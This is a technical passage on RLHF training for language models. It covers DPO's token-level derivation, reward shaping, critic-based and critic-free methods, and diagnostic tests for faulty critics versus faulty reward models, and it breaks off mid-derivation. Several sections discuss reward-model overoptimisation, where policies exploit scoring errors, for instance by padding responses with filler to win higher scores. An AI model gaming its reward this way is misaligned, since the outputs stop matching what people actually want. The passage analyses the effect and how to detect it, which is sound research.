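Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method for training a policy directly on comparisons, depends on this identity. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses, and $V^*(x)$ is the same for both. DPO therefore replaces each reward with a log-ratio and trains the policy by minimising

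$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

This needs no reward model, no new responses and no critic. The original derivation treats the whole response as one action. In *From r to Q\**, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derive the same loss by treating each token as an action. Under their derivation, each token's log-ratio at the optimum is the token's reward plus the change the token causes in the softened value.

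The identity is exact only for the optimal policy, but any policy is optimal for some reward. If the reward at each token is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, then $\pi_\theta$ is optimal and every softened value is zero. A DPO policy therefore always satisfies the softened equations for the reward it implies, even if that reward is wrong. DPO recovers the optimal policy for people's actual preferences only if those preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the comparisons cover the possible responses, and the fit is exact. A real dataset covers very few responses, so DPO may raise the probability of responses that nobody has compared. Rafailov and colleagues leave open whether DPO works better than reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

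Their derivation does explain the odd finding that DPO often makes even the preferred responses less likely. The average of $\beta$ times the log-ratio over the reference model's own responses is $-\beta$ times a KL divergence, so it is negative once the policy differs from the reference model. In the table above, the average of the four sums is −0.096, even though the policy is optimal. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first, so the probability of those responses tends to fall.

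The evidence that DPO learns which tokens matter is mostly qualitative. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries, then introduced two errors into a summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary to 250k and the job to a management position. The log-ratios changed mainly at the two errors. A few such examples don't show how often the method finds the right tokens.

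Another test used beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and extends the most probable ones. If a policy's log-probabilities reflect rewards, this should find better responses. With five beams, the win rate against the preferred summaries rose by 10 to 15 percentage points on 256 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. More beams produced much longer summaries and lower win rates, which suggests that the search was exploiting errors in the implied reward.

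### Why many token rewards share one optimal policy

In the example, an ordinary reward model gives the first token 0 and the last token 1.0, while the log-ratios give them 0.091 and 0.113. Yet both sets of rewards lead to the same optimal policy. Ng, Harada and Russell proved the general result in 1999. Let $\Phi(s)$, the potential, be any function of the state that is zero after the end, and define a new reward

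$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The new reward has the same optimal policies as the old one. With $\gamma = 1$, the extra terms sum to $-\Phi(x)$ over a response. This changes the total reward of every response to the prompt by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same, with or without a KL penalty. If the potential is the softened value $V^*$, the new reward equals $\beta$ times the optimal policy's log-ratios.

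The potential has to depend only on the text so far, so the theorem doesn't cover the attention-based shares described earlier.

Shaping also leaves PPO's advantages unchanged if the critic adapts fully. The new value of every state is the old one minus $\Phi(s)$, so the potentials cancel in each TD error:

$$r + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \big[V(s') - \Phi(s')\big] - \big[V(s) - \Phi(s)\big] = r + V(s') - V(s)$$

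Shaping the reward changes how much the critic has to learn. If the potential is close to the value, the critic only has to predict the small difference between them, and its errors may be smaller. Shaped rewards should therefore help most when the critic is poor and the λ used to estimate advantages for the policy update is below 1.

### Using a preference-trained policy to reward tokens

Reinforced Token Optimization, the method in *DPO Meets PPO*, turns this into a training procedure. Zhong and colleagues first train a policy with DPO, use it to derive a reward for every token, and then train another policy on these rewards with PPO. They report scores above ordinary PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 points on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which a language model judges chat responses. They also say the method matched PPO with an eighth of the data and kept improving after PPO had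 stopped.

With an exact DPO policy, the extra PPO stage could achieve nothing. Suppose the only reward is the DPO policy's log-ratio times $\beta$, and PPO uses a KL penalty with the same $\beta$. The reference model cancels, and the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\Big]$$

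The optimal policy is the DPO policy, so any improvement over DPO has to come from something else, such as a different penalty, an additional reward, or PPO's use of new responses when the DPO fit is imperfect. An improvement over ordinary PPO is easier to explain, because the token rewards leave the critic less to estimate. But the two methods also learn their rewards differently, so the benchmark gains don't isolate the effect of per-token rewards.

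### Learning the action value instead of the policy

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (KLQ) rearranges the softened equation for the log-ratio and uses it to define an action value:

$$Q_\theta(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + V_\theta(s)$$

The method keeps a critic, the output $V_\theta$, but has no separate policy loss. It samples responses from the current policy and trains $Q_\theta$ with a squared-error loss. The target mixes observed rewards with the model's own predictions, weighted by λ as in GAE. Since the policy is part of $Q_\theta$, fitting the action values also changes the policy.

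Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 50% under both the policy and the reference model, $V_\theta(s)$ is 0.5, and $\beta = 0.1$. The targets are 0.7 for one token and 0.3 for the other. An exact fit raises the first token's probability to 98% and $V_\theta(s)$ to 0.63. This is a very large step for one batch. The method can limit it by setting each target only a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the current prediction to the original target. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the targets are 0.54 and 0.46, and the first token's probability rises only to 69%.

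The fraction $\alpha$ also determines which version of PPO the method matches. In that version, the penalty for moving away from the previous policy has coefficient $\beta(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. All the experiments in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* used $\alpha = 1$, which makes this coefficient zero. The matching PPO would then have no limit on the change from one policy to the next, apart from the usual penalty on drift from the reference model. The proof also assumes an exact fit to each batch, whereas real training takes only a few gradient steps per batch.

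The experiments trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and respond in dialogues, using learned reward models and 75,000 episodes per run. PPO and KLQ both used settings originally chosen for PPO and reached similar rewards at similar KL divergences. GPT-4o mini nevertheless preferred KLQ's responses at every penalty coefficient tested. The size of KLQ's lead is very uncertain, because each comparison used only 32 prompts, with each pair of responses judged in both orders, and the plotted intervals have 80% coverage.

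A smaller test in the same paper suggests that bootstrapping helped KLQ. *Back to Basics* found that it hurt PPO with a learned reward, but the two results don't directly conflict because KLQ uses its predictions to fit action values.

### Training on the Bellman residual

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, remove the critic network but keep the softened Bellman equation. Their method (TBRM) reads the action values from the policy's logits, the numbers that a language model converts into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so at each position the network has one spare number that can represent the state's value. In the units used above, the residual at one token is

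$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + V_\theta(s) - r(s,a) - V_\theta(s')$$

An older method, Bellman residual minimisation, squares this error at every token. With one reward at the end, most of these errors compare the network only with its own predictions. TBRM instead squares a single residual for the complete response. Adding up the token residuals cancels the intermediate values and leaves

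$$V_\theta(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - r(x,y)$$

If this residual is zero for every response, the policy is optimal, because the identity behind DPO then holds and the probabilities have to add up to 1. In the two-branch example, if the policy still equals the reference model and $V_\theta(x)$ is 0.7, the response that scores 1.0 has a residual of −0.3, so training makes that response more likely and raises $V_\theta(x)$. All the tokens share this error, so a single response doesn't show which of them deserved the credit.

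*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026), which applies TBRM to arithmetic, says that working with complete responses avoids the double-sampling problem, but the token-level version doesn't have this problem either. The problem arises when the next state is random, because the squared error from one sample then includes the randomness of the transition, and an unbiased gradient needs two independent next states. Appending a token is deterministic, and the softened value sums over all possible next tokens instead of sampling one. Yuan, Chen and colleagues give a better reason for using complete responses, which is that rewards for individual tokens are missing or very sparse.

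On six mathematics benchmarks, TBRM's average accuracy was 1.3 percentage points above GRPO's, and with Qwen2.5-Math-7B it reached up to 30.5% on AIME 2024. Under comparable conditions it also beat PPO, with one response per prompt, 22.5% less training time and 33% less GPU memory. TBRM provably approaches the best policy under the KL penalty, even if another policy generated the responses. The proof assumes that the network can represent the required action values, which a finite model may not be able to do.

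These results come from tasks whose answers can be checked. Training a reward model on comparisons leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt, and $V_\theta(x)$ would also have to learn that constant, possibly from a single response. DPO avoids this difficulty because the constant cancels between the two responses in a pair.

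## Telling a faulty critic from a faulty reward model

When a PPO run goes wrong, the critic may be predicting the reward model's scores poorly, or the scores themselves may be wrong. A faulty critic needs more training or less influence on the advantages. If the reward model is faulty, a more accurate critic would only predict its mistakes more precisely, so the remedy is to collect better comparisons or stop the run earlier.

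The critic's distance from the deserved value of a prefix is the sum of these two errors:

$$V_\phi(s) - V^\pi_{r^*}(s) = \underbrace{\big[V_\phi(s) - V^\pi_{\hat r}(s)\big]}_{\text{critic's error}} + \underbrace{\big[V^\pi_{\hat r}(s) - V^\pi_{r^*}(s)\big]}_{\text{reward model's error, } D(s)}$$

The run records learned scores, so its data can reveal the critic's error. Measuring $D(s)$ takes outside evidence because the run doesn't record deserved scores. The two errors can also cancel. For example, if a prefix has a learned value of 0.8 and a deserved value of 0.5, a critic that predicts 0.5 underestimates the learned value by 0.3 but matches the deserved value.

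### Random and systematic scoring errors

Let $z$ be the error in a response's score. Squared-error regression predicts the mean, so with enough data and no KL penalty the critic approaches

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^* \mid s] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[z \mid s]$$

If the errors average zero for every prefix, the second term disappears. If they have a standard deviation of 1 and the critic in effect averages over 400 responses with similar prefixes, the noise left in its prediction is about $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$. If instead the reward model adds 0.01 for every token and responses average 60 tokens, the prediction is 0.6 too high, and more data doesn't reduce the error.

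The critic also learns which tokens raise the expected bonus. If an opening such as "There are several reasons" adds 40 tokens to the expected length, the opening raises the learned value by 0.4. With an exact critic, the advantage of that opening is 0.4 too high on average at every λ.

Random errors still affect the policy. At λ = 1, the advantage contains the full error in the response's score, however good the critic is, and only averaging over many responses removes it. Below λ = 1, the critic's predictions replace part of the score, which removes some of the noise. A frozen reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so if the policy starts to repeat an overrated response, the same error recurs each time.

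Mistakes in human labels can become systematic errors in the reward model. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, study reward models trained on yes-or-no ratings of single responses. Let $\mu(x)$ be the probability that a rater marks a good response as bad, and $\nu(x)$ the probability of the opposite mistake. Then

$$P(\text{marked good} \mid x) = \big(1 - \mu(x) - \nu(x)\big)\,P(\text{good} \mid x) + \nu(x)$$

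Raters can mark a good response as bad or a bad one as good. If these two error rates are the same for every response and add up to less than 1, better responses still get more good marks, but the order can change if the rates vary between responses. Suppose a response has an 80% chance of being good, and raters miss 40% of the good cases but never mark a bad one as good. It gets a good mark only 48% of the time, so it ranks below a response that has a 60% chance of being good and is always judged correctly. More labels of the same kind would only reinforce the wrong order in the reward model.

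CleanRM estimates the error rates for each response from a small set of reliable labels, 5% of the training data in the experiments, and corrects the reward model's loss. On three datasets with simulated label errors, $R^2$ against the clean labels rose from −0.19 to 0.34, from 0.38 to 0.48 and from 0.65 to 0.80. Pan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO. Its score on the safety benchmark HarmBench was 0.79 with the corrected reward model and 0.67 with the uncorrected one. GRPO has no critic, so this gain came entirely from correcting the reward model.

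### Reward-model overoptimisation

A reward model that is accurate on ordinary responses can still fail once a policy has trained against it for long enough. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of those labels. They then trained policies against a proxy using PPO, with no KL penalty in most runs. Training never used the gold scores, so the researchers could use them to check whether the policy was really improving. They also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and picks the response with the highest proxy score from $n$ samples.

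With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The fitted curves for the gold score are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. (This $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient.) Setting the slopes to zero puts the peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, which can delay the peak considerably. At $\alpha = 1$, for example, reducing $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the reinforcement learning peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20.

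Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and the formula then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold very close to the start, because its slope is infinite there.

Best-of-n has no critic, so a bad critic can't explain its decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 win rates in place of gold scores and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which have no critic either. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but didn't prevent the decline.

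Gao and colleagues also considered what purely random errors would do. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Each extra point of proxy score then brings an expected gold gain of

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise has half the variance of the gold score, the gold score rises by two thirds of a point for each point gained on the proxy. This gain is smaller than the proxy's but never negative, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to systematic failures outside the reward model's training data. For instance, a reward model may have learned from answers of moderate length that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

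"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that a KL penalty in PPO didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, so it worked like stopping early. The paper warns that this result may depend on the settings. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

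A newer study measures how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start from a simple model in which the deserved scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons mentions at most $2M$ responses and carries no information about any others. The most it can do is identify the best of those $2M$, which is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ above average. A limit of $K$ on the KL divergence gives a second ceiling, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. If a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

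$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Under this model, the useful KL divergence grows with the logarithm of $M$, so a dataset 500 times larger supports only about 6 more units of divergence ($\log 500 \approx 6.2$).

The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, the researchers took the peak gold score over best-of-n with $n$ up to 8,192. The peak rose in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.99. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well (0.990 against 0.992), so the data are stronger evidence against much faster growth than for the exact formula.

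The trend held when Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them. The chance of a reversal depended only on the gap between the gold scores, so these errors didn't favour any kind of response, unlike the ones in *CleanRM*. The study covers best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, not policy training. Its KL budgets don't apply to PPO, which needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

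### The claim that a better critic absorbs reward errors

Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *VRPO*, argue that a stronger critic can correct noisy rewards. They add two components to it.

One is an information bottleneck. The critic converts the text into a set of random numbers $z$, choosing the mean and standard deviation of each, and predicts the return $\hat R$ from these numbers alone. Its loss is

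$$-\log q(\hat R \mid z) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z \mid s)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of $z$, $q$ is the predictor, and $\beta$ sets the penalty on information. The second term is zero if the numbers are pure noise, so the critic keeps information about the text only if it improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty.

The other component is a frozen language-model output layer, which turns the critic's internal features into next-token probabilities. At the roughly 80% of positions where uncertainty is highest, extra losses concentrate these probabilities and raise the probability of the token that actually appears. This is meant to keep the features tied to the meaning of the text when the rewards are unreliable.

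The dialogue experiment trained an assistant that answers phone calls for a user. The reward model learned from 36,000 labelled samples, the policy trained on 80,000 further conversations, and both started from Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o applied a fixed rubric to measure whether the assistant completed the task, handled the details of the request and replied appropriately. The table gives the average of these three percentages. All runs started from a model that scored 85.87.

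| Method | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 150 | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 88.17 | 81.40 | 52.40 | 40.13 |
| GRPO | 83.63 | 48.10 | 39.10 | 36.17 |
| PPO with the improvements in the reward model | 85.47 | 81.00 | 55.53 | 47.67 |
| VRPO | 88.13 | 88.07 | 85.33 | 83.80 |

With VRPO, task completion alone rose from 72.1% to 75.9% at step 100, then fell to 68.9% by the end. Average response length stayed between 94 and 95 with VRPO but grew sharply with PPO and GRPO.

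VRPO prevented the collapse, but it didn't produce a better policy than PPO had at step 50, and it ended two points below the starting model. Early stopping would have made the two methods nearly equal. GRPO, which has no critic, collapsed first, and responses grew longer under both baselines, so the reward model is the more likely cause of the collapse. Zhu and colleagues compare the methods at equal numbers of steps, not at equal KL divergence, so VRPO may have lasted longer partly because its policy changed more slowly.

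They also trained models on mathematics problems with majority votes as labels. In one setting, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 39.5% for PPO, 38.5% with only the bottleneck, 39.3% with only the language losses and 42.4% with both. Neither component improved accuracy on its own, and more than half of the combined gain came from AMC23, a set of 40 problems.

### What a baseline can't correct

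A critic used only as a baseline can't correct a biased reward. At λ = 1, improving the critic doesn't change the expected gradient, which still includes all the reward model's systematic errors. Any correction has to come from bootstrapping or from the way the optimisation proceeds.

Take a reward model that adds 0.01 per token to a deserved score of 0.5. After 50 tokens, the policy can end the response or continue with 50 tokens of filler. The learned scores are 1.0 and 1.5, although the filler adds nothing. These are the advantages of the two choices, with no KL penalty:

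| Critic's prediction | λ | Ending now | First filler token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number $b$ at this point | 1 | $1.0 - b$ | $1.5 - b$ |
| 0.5 everywhere | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 everywhere | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

At λ = 1, filler leads by 0.5 for every $b$. A critic that predicts the learned scores exactly gives filler the same lead at every λ. The critic that predicts the deserved score removes the incentive to pad at the two lower settings, but it overcorrects by favoring ending now, which should have no advantage either.

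To correct a systematic bias in the reward model, the critic has to mispredict the returns on which it trains. The observed scores in its targets keep pulling its predictions towards the value under the learned reward model. A bottleneck can discard details that hardly affect the return, but length predicts the return well when the reward model gives longer responses higher scores, so training encourages the critic to keep that information. Bootstrapping from a good critic can therefore reduce random reward noise, as Zhu and colleagues claim, but their experiments don't establish that it corrects systematic bias.

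A better critic could also help through optimisation. The guarantee at λ = 1 applies to the average gradient before clipping and normalisation. A better critic reduces the noise in each step and changes which tokens reach the clipping limit and how much normalisation enlarges the advantages. The policy may then drift more slowly. Comparing PPO and VRPO at λ = 1 and equal KL divergence would help to separate these explanations. If VRPO still did better, its lead would have to come from optimisation.

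### Checking the critic

The most direct check is to sample several fresh continuations from a stored prefix and average their returns, which gives an unbiased estimate of the prefix's value. This works because a language model can resume from any stored prefix. *VinePPO* (2024) compared critics with such estimates on mathematical reasoning. The critics often predicted the expected return poorly and barely beat random choice when comparing alternative next steps. Shan and colleagues later found a similar weakness in one-pass critics.

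VinePPO then replaced the critic with the average rewards of continuations. It outperformed PPO and other baselines on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K, and needed as little as a third of the running time. It also reached higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy. More accurate values helped because the reward was for correct answers. With a learned reward, the same reward model scores the continuations, so their average approaches the value under that model. Continuations can therefore expose a faulty critic but not a faulty reward model. In the filler example, their average would be 1.5 after the first filler token.

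A practical version is to freeze the policy, pick 200 prefixes at random positions and sample 16 continuations from each. That makes 3,200 responses, about six batches of the size used for InstructGPT. The scores need the same normalisation and KL penalty as in training. Each average over 16 continuations is noisy, which inflates the measured error. If the mean squared difference from the critic is 0.30 and returns from one prefix have a variance of 1.6, then 1.6/16 = 0.10 of it is noise and 0.20 is the critic's own error. Plotting the average error against position is also useful, because predictions that are too low early in a response can push the policy towards stopping.

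Explained variance is cheaper, since it needs no extra responses:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G_t - V_\phi(s_t))}{\operatorname{Var}(G_t)}$$

Explained variance should compare the critic's predictions with observed returns $G_t$ from responses on which the critic hasn't yet trained. Many programs instead use the critic's training targets, which include its own predictions when λ < 1. Suppose two 100-token responses score 0.1 and 0.9, while the critic predicts 0.9 throughout the first and 0.1 throughout the second. At λ = 0, the targets match the predictions everywhere except at the last token, so the explained variance is 0.96. Against the observed returns, it is −3. Qi and colleagues saw a similarly misleading result in an unstable run. *VRPO* reports rising explained variance, but also calculates it from GAE-derived returns, so the rise is weak evidence that the critic had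 learned the actual scores.

Even an exact critic has an explained variance below 1, because later tokens affect the return. If they account for half the return's variance, the highest possible explained variance is 0.5. Constant errors don't change explained variance, so a critic that is 2 points too high everywhere gets the same value as an exact one. The average of $G_t - V_\phi(s_t)$ reveals such an offset.

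Differences between prompts can make a critic look better than it is. Suppose the average score has a variance of 4 across prompts, perhaps because comparisons don't determine the reward model's constant offset for each prompt, and scores for responses to the same prompt have a variance of 1. A critic that predicts only each prompt's average explains 80% of the variance but doesn't distinguish good tokens from bad ones. If the batch contains several responses per prompt, subtracting each prompt's average from both the returns and the predictions removes this effect.

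A value can't lie outside the range of possible returns, so the range of the critic's predictions is another quick check. With an ordinary reward model, the predictions can in practice be compared with the lowest and highest returns observed so far, including KL penalties. A few predictions slightly outside that range may only mean that the sample missed the extremes, but many predictions far outside it suggest that the critic is extrapolating badly.

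### Checking the reward model

A critic can pass all these tests while the reward model is wrong. KL divergence and response length indicate where to look for reward model errors. Plotting the reward against KL divergence instead of training steps makes runs of the same method easier to compare. People should first inspect checkpoints where the reward keeps rising at a high divergence.

If responses get longer as the reward rises, comparing scores among responses of similar length shows how much of the gain remains. Adding empty sentences to existing answers and scoring them again tests directly for a length bias. A critic can also change response length, as in the collapse on long reasoning. Restarting from the same checkpoint with a policy λ of 1 removes the critic's bias. If the trend in length continues, the cause is more likely to be the reward, the penalty for unfinished responses or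 the way the loss is averaged.

Only human judgement on held-out prompts can settle whether the higher scores are deserved. In a blind test, people compare responses from the starting policy and several checkpoints. If the trained policy's response typically leads by 1 in raw score, the reward model predicts that people will choose it about 73% of the time. With 400 comparisons, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so a result of 50% would be clear evidence against the scores. Comparing predicted and actual choices on pairs of responses from the starting policy shows how well calibrated the reward model was before PPO training. A second reward model is cheaper than human judges, but it may share the first one's errors if both were trained on similar comparisons.

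Best-of-n sampling can test the reward model without PPO. The starting policy generates 16 responses per prompt, and people compare the one with the highest reward with a random response from the same set. If they don't prefer the highest-scoring responses, the critic can't be responsible. If they do, that supports the reward model only near the starting policy, because best-of-16 has a KL divergence from that policy of at most $\log 16 - 15/16 \approx 1.8$, and a PPO run may reach a much larger one.

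Several of these symptoms have more than one possible cause, so the table also gives the test to run next.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises, but people like the responses less | Reward model | Best-of-n from the starting policy, judged by people |
| Reward and length rise together | Length bias in the reward model | Score the same answers with empty sentences added |
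| Responses shorten early while the policy's λ is below 1 | Critic too low early in responses | Restart from the same checkpoint with a policy λ of 1 |
| Explained variance is high against training targets but low against observed returns | Critic learning from its own predictions | Train the critic with λ = 1 |
| Many predictions lie far outside the observed returns | Critic | Fresh continuations from those prefixes |
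| Explained variance is high overall but near zero within prompts | Critic has learned only prompt averages | Compare alternative next segments, using continuations |
| Predictions become wrong by a constant after the reward model changes | Critic out of date | Freeze the policy and train the critic on the new scores |
| Predictions match fresh continuations, but people disagree with the scores | Reward model | Collect comparisons of the current policy's responses |
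| The same decline occurs with a group baseline | Reward model | Human comparison of checkpoints at equal KL divergence |
| KL divergence rises, but the reward doesn't | Noisy or biased advantages | Larger batch with a policy λ of 1, then fresh continuations |

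## Deciding whether to keep the critic

Developers can repair or remove a critic that fails these checks. If they remove it, they have to compute the baseline from the scores, and critic-free methods differ mainly in which scores they average.

### Baselines without a critic

Suppose the policy samples $K$ responses to one prompt, with total rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$. RLOO, the method Ahmadian and colleagues recommend, compares each response with the average of the others:

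$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - b_i, \qquad b_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

The policy samples the other responses independently, so $b_i$ doesn't depend on any token of response $i$, and the gradient stays correct on average. GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group, $\bar R$, and divides by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma_R$. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}, \qquad A_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = R_i - \bar R = \frac{K-1}{K}\,A_i^{\text{RLOO}}$$

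The last equality holds because $\bar R = R_i/K + (K-1)\,b_i/K$. Including a response's own reward in its baseline therefore only shrinks the advantage by a fixed factor.

The four scores of the earlier two-branch example, with no KL penalty, give these advantages.

| Score | Average of the other three | RLOO | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.3 | 1.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.733 | −0.133 | −0.1 | −0.53 |
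| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.767 | −0.267 | −0.2 | −1.07 |

If the scores were 0.73, 0.69, 0.70 and 0.68, a tenth as far apart, the RLOO and Dr. GRPO advantages would be ten times smaller, but GRPO's would be the same. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best response is preferred to the worst 62% of the time in the first group and 51% of the time in the second. GRPO therefore gives a near tie as much weight as a clearer preference.

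Right-or-wrong rewards limit this effect. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* points out that in a group of up to 16 answers, some right and some wrong, the standard deviation of the rewards is at least 0.24. Continuous rewards have no such minimum. In one of the paper's control tasks, the 95th percentile of the groups' standard deviations grew to 657 times the 5th, and GRPO performed worse with division by the standard deviation than without it. A reward model's scores are also continuous, which is a reason to leave the division out in RLHF.

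Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, normalise over the whole batch instead. Their main version needs only one response per prompt. It computes the observed return from each token, including the later KL penalties, and standardises it:

$$G_t = r(x,y) - \beta \sum_{i=t}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i \mid s_i)}, \qquad A_t = \frac{G_t - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(G)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(G)}$$

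A second version samples several responses per prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and then normalises the results over the batch. It also moves the KL penalty into the loss, using the k2 form described earlier.

The version with one response per prompt doesn't remove constants that differ between prompts. Suppose a batch contains the four responses above and four to another prompt, whose scores are all 2 points higher. The batch mean is 1.7 and the standard deviation is 1.02, so the advantages for the first prompt are −0.69, −1.08, −0.98 and −1.18. This update makes even the best of those responses less likely. The error cancels on average, as with any constant baseline, but it adds noise that a group baseline would remove.

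### What the critic adds and what it costs

A group baseline gives every token in a response the same advantage, apart from any KL penalty at each token. In the two-branch example, the value after *a* is 0.8, and its two endings score 1.0 and 0.6. For the weight that raises the odds of the first ending relative to the second, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second. With the prompt's value of 0.7 as the baseline, the two endings contribute 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and −0.1 × −0.5 = 0.05 to the gradient, an average of 0.10. With the critic's value of 0.8 as the baseline, the average is the same, but each ending contributes exactly 0.10, so the estimate doesn't vary with which ending is sampled.

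At λ = 1, then, the critic's credit for individual tokens takes the form of less noise. How much less depends on the group it replaces. If a prompt's scores have variance $s^2$, the RLOO advantage has variance

$$s^2 + \frac{s^2}{K-1} = \frac{K}{K-1}\,s^2$$

This is $2s^2$ for pairs, $1.33s^2$ for groups of four and $1.14s^2$ for groups of eight. A critic that predicts each prompt's average perfectly but nothing more would reduce it only to $s^2$. To be worth using over a group of eight, a critic has to predict how responses to the same prompt will differ. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) argues that critic-free training already passes some value-like information back to earlier tokens through attention, but its proof replaces discrete tokens with a continuous approximation.

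Dropping the critic mainly saves memory. In a common setup, a network in training takes about 16 bytes per parameter, for 16-bit weights and gradients and 32-bit optimiser data, while a frozen network takes 2. With four networks of 8 billion parameters each, PPO needs 128 GB for the policy, 128 GB for the critic and 16 GB each for the reference and reward models, a total of 288 GB before activations. Removing the critic cuts this to 160 GB. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that only the policy and reference model remain if a written rule replaces the reward model. The total is then 144 GB. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) mentions the option of sharing a network between the policy and critic. This saves most of the same memory but brings back the interference described earlier.

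### The batch size at which GRPO catches up

*To Critic Or Not To Critic*, by Wei, Pu and colleagues, tests when keeping the critic is worthwhile. They did more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and varied the batch size, the amount of bootstrapping and the task. Batch size is the number of responses, so a GRPO batch of 1,024 with groups of 16 covers 64 prompts, while a PPO batch of the same size covers 1,024. All methods used the same policy objective and received a single reward at the end of each attempt.

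Their theory concerns the direction of the gradient, because common optimisers such as AdamW largely ignore its length. Let $g$ be the true policy gradient, and let the estimate from one response have mean $\mu$ and total variance $V$. Two numbers describe a method. Its alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between $\mu$ and $g$, which is 1 if the method is right on average. Its noise scale is $\nu = V/\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. Averaging over a batch of $B$ responses leaves the mean unchanged and divides the variance by $B$, so the batch estimate $\hat g_B$ has

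$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g_B \rVert^2 = \lVert\mu\rVert^2\,(1 + \nu/B)$$

The part of $\hat g_B$ that points along $g$ has an average length of $c\,\lVert\mu\rVert$. Dividing this by the typical length of $\hat g_B$ gives the approximation

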